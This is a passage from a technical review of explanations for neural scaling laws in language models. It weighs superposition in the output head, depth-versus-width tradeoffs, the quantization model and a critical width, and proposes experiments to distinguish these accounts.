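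But the output head is only the last step, and Shi and colleagues point out that Liu and colleagues did not measure any intermediate layer. Shi and colleagues conclude that the fit supports a particular interpretation of the head but does not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. Liu and colleagues partly accept this. They distinguish the loss caused by limited representation from the loss that arises when the transformer layers process the text, and they studied only the first.

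### Depth grows with width

In all four families, wider models also have more layers. Across the families, the number of parameters grows as about m^2.5, so a model twice as wide has about 5.7 times as many parameters. The added width alone would account for a factor of four, and the extra layers for most of the rest. The fitted exponent could therefore reflect depth as well as width.

Liu and colleagues reply that the loss is the sum of a width part and a depth part, and that developers choose close to the best shape for a given number of parameters. Near that shape, the two parts should be balanced and fall together.

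This reply has some force. Suppose that the width part is c/m and the depth part is e/ℓ^s, where ℓ is the number of layers. The number of parameters is roughly proportional to m²ℓ, so at a fixed budget, making the model 1% wider means giving up about 2% of its layers. At the best shape this exchange brings no gain, so

c/m = 2s · e/ℓ^s.

The depth part is then a fixed fraction of the width part, and both fall as 1/m for any value of s. An exponent near 1 therefore cannot show how much of the loss comes from width.

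Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, later gave a more specific answer. They propose that

L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀,

where τ measures training time, adjusted for the learning rate. The 1/ℓ term comes from *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), by the same group, which attributes it to many layers doing similar work and averaging out one another's errors. Why layers should behave so similarly is a further question, which *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) takes up.

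With s = 1, the width part is twice the depth part at the best shape. For Chinchilla, the calculated best ratio of width to number of layers is about 64, and ratios from about 20 to 180 raise the reducible loss by less than 5%. If real families add layers more slowly than is optimal under this formula, their depth part falls more slowly than 1/m, which might explain why the fitted exponents are slightly below 1.

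The formula fits the Pythia and Chinchilla losses well. But Liu and Gore chose the exponents in advance and fitted only the coefficients, so other exponents might also fit. They acknowledge that the Pythia models cover too narrow a range of sizes to be conclusive about width and depth. In Farseer, another family they examined, width is exactly proportional to depth, so the width and depth terms can't be separated.

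### Other explanations for the power law

Theories that don't mention superposition also predict power laws. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a network learns separate pieces of knowledge, called quanta, starting with the most frequently useful. A larger model learns more of them. If how often the quanta are useful follows a power law, so does the loss. The arithmetic is the same as for dropped features under weak superposition, with quanta in place of features.

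Michaud and colleagues used a language model's gradients to sort its predictions into skills. They tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills follow a power law consistent with the measured scaling exponent. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from more basic assumptions about data, and concludes that networks learn these subtasks gradually and in parallel.

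However, when α is 1, this model predicts an exponent of 0 for model size, which *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes clearly contradicts observation. Token frequencies have an α close to 1, but this cannot rule out the theory because skills, such as closing a bracket, are not tokens.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two sources of power laws. In the resolution-limited case, the data lie on a smooth surface that a larger model approximates more finely, and the exponent depends on the data. In the variance-limited case, a finite network differs from an infinitely wide one by a random error whose effect on the loss shrinks as 1/m.

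An exponent near 1 can therefore arise without superposition. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) calls exponents of this size "trivial scaling" because they arise easily. Liu and colleagues reply that the variance-limited case applies when the width grows towards infinity on a fixed dataset, which leaves the model with spare capacity. They think language models instead have far more features to learn than dimensions.

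These theories could each describe a different part of the loss. Liu and colleagues attribute learning skills and fitting functions mainly to the transformer layers. If so, quanta might explain the part of the loss that comes from the layers, and overlap the part that comes from the output head.

### A critical width

The toy networks with strong superposition represented every feature because negative weight decay pushed them to. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) asked how many features the network would represent without negative weight decay. They used 10,000 equally common features, with k = 50 active on average.

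In narrow networks, some features had directions of substantial length and the rest had directions of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. As width grew, more features had directions of substantial length, until all of them did. Even the narrowest networks represented more features than they had dimensions, so there was superposition both before and after that point.

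Comparing the cost of dropping features with the cost of storing them explains the transition. If the network drops everything, the error per input is k times the average squared value, or 50 × 4/3 ≈ 67, whatever the width. If it stores everything, the interference on each reading has a variance proportional to k/m, and the negative bias that suppresses false readings also makes the k active readings too low. Each active feature therefore has a squared error that grows with k/m, and the total grows with k²/m. For a large network, Guo and colleagues derive a total of approximately

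2σ²k² ln(d/k) / m,

where σ² is the variance of the active values, ⅓ here. In the example this is about 8,830/m. At a width of 1,000 the total error is about 9, far below 67, so storing everything is better. At a width of 100 it would be about 88, so the network does better to drop some features. The formula is only rough at such a small width. In general, the critical width grows like k ln(d/k), the same form as the compressed-sensing width in an earlier section.

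The loss depends only weakly on the width m below the critical width and falls as 1/m above it. More uneven feature frequencies raise the critical width but lower the loss, because the network gives frequent features more of its representation space.

The result limits where the 1/m rule can apply. If the 11.7 million live entries in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were independent features, with fewer than 300 active per token, k ln(d/k) would be at most about 3,200, which is close to the width of many language models. The constant multiplying k ln(d/k) is unknown, so a layer could easily be on either side of the transition. The output head's width is probably far above the transition, since only one token is correct at a time. The evidence for 1/m in the head may therefore not apply to earlier layers.

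### Learning features in parallel

Superposition might also affect how fast the loss falls during training. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to multiply each of 1,024 features by a fixed amount. Feature i had a frequency proportional to i^(−α) and a target multiplier of i^(−β), so features with higher i were rarer and less important.

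Without superposition, the network learns each feature separately, at a speed proportional to its frequency. Common features finish early, while rare ones wait. Chen and colleagues derive that the loss falls with training time t as

t^(−(α+2β−1)/α),

and their experiments matched this closely. For α = 1.1 and β = 0, the exponent is 0.09, so doubling the training time removes only about 6% of the loss.

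They then compressed the features into 128, 256 or 512 dimensions with a fixed random matrix. During the middle of training, the exponent rose to about 1 for all the values of α and β they tried, so doubling the training time halved the loss. They attribute this to the random matrix mixing rare features with common ones, which lets the network learn all of them at similar rates. Late in training, the loss levels off at a minimum set by the narrow layer.

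Chen and colleagues observed the exponent of 1 but did not derive it. They could explain why mixing makes learning faster and more uniform in a linear version, but the exponent of 1 appeared only with a ReLU and a bias. The networks without superposition had neither, so the networks being compared differed in more than the amount of sharing. The compression was also random and fixed, whereas a language model learns its feature directions.

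Language models do not seem to show this exponent. Liu and Gore, who also co-wrote this study, fit the training curves of Pythia models with an exponent of ⅓ and attribute it to the softmax. Superposition may still equalise learning rates in such models, but something else appears to determine how fast the loss falls overall.

### Dividing parameters between width and depth

If overlap were the only cause of loss, the best model of a given size would be as wide as possible with very few layers. Real models are deeper than that, so Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, looked for a measure that covers the whole network. They compute how much each output changes when each input coordinate changes slightly, collect these slopes in a matrix J, and take

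G = average of JᵀJ over many inputs, F = √(sum of the squared entries of G).

F is large when the outputs react strongly to the input and many input coordinates have similar effects. The paper calls this "gradient superposition". F measures how the network responds to its input and does not count features, so this is not superposition as defined in the first section.

They trained small transformers that read text byte by byte, in 152 combinations of width, depth and size, at 12 parameter budgets from 0.3 million to 50 million. At each of the five budgets from 10 million up, shapes with lower loss also had lower F, with correlations of at least 0.95. At 1 million and 1.6 million parameters, the correlations were about −0.19 and −0.06. The pattern seems to appear only above some minimum size, and nobody knows whether it continues above 50 million parameters.

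Sun, Yang and colleagues suggest that a poor shape amplifies errors. In linear regression, fitting noise along directions that the data barely constrain produces large coefficients, which increase both the prediction error and the slopes. They proved this for regression and offer it as an interpretation for language models.

One of their results shows why a low F is not enough. In a toy autoencoder that compressed 1,000 features into two dimensions, F and the loss rose and fell together as the training set grew. But with 40,000 training examples, always guessing the average input gave a slightly lower loss (0.9924) than the network did (0.9932). A constant guess has an F of zero, yet it contains no information about individual features.

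The best combinations of depth and width test the scaling formula more directly. In the fit by Sun, Yang and colleagues, the best number of layers grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.46, and the best width as the number of parameters to the power 0.27. Ten times as many parameters then means 2.9 times as many layers and 1.9 times the width, whereas in Liu and Gore's formula both grow by a factor of about 2.15. The models in the shape study were tiny, and each budget came with a different amount of training data, so this disagreement may disappear at larger sizes. If it persists, either the width term or the depth term has the wrong exponent.

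### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change. In the model families measured so far, width, depth and number of parameters increase together, so their effects are hard to separate. Training models with every combination of, say, five widths and five depths on the same text would let researchers estimate the exponents for width and depth separately instead of assuming them.

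That would still not show whether overlap in the output head causes the part of the loss that depends on width. One could test this by adding a matrix just before the head that compresses the final residual-stream vector from m to r numbers. This would shrink the space in which token directions overlap while keeping the rest of the network at full width.

| Change | If overlap in the head causes the width part | If the number of learned skills does |
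|---|---|---|
| Halve r, keep m | The width part roughly doubles | Little change until r is very small |
| Double m, keep r | The width part hardly changes | The loss keeps falling |
| Make the frequencies steeper, from α = 1.2 to 1.4 | The width exponent stays near 1 | The width exponent rises from about 0.2 to 0.4 |

The last row needs an artificial language, in which the experimenter can set the frequencies of skills as well as tokens. Changing these frequencies also changes how predictable the text is, so each language would need its own estimate of L₀.

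Shrinking r also reduces the combinations of token probabilities that the head can express. A further experiment could keep r and m fixed and add a training penalty that changes only the overlaps between rows, measured after subtracting the average row so that harmless shared components don't count. If interference causes the loss, models with larger overlaps should have higher loss by a predictable amount, even with the same width, depth and training text.
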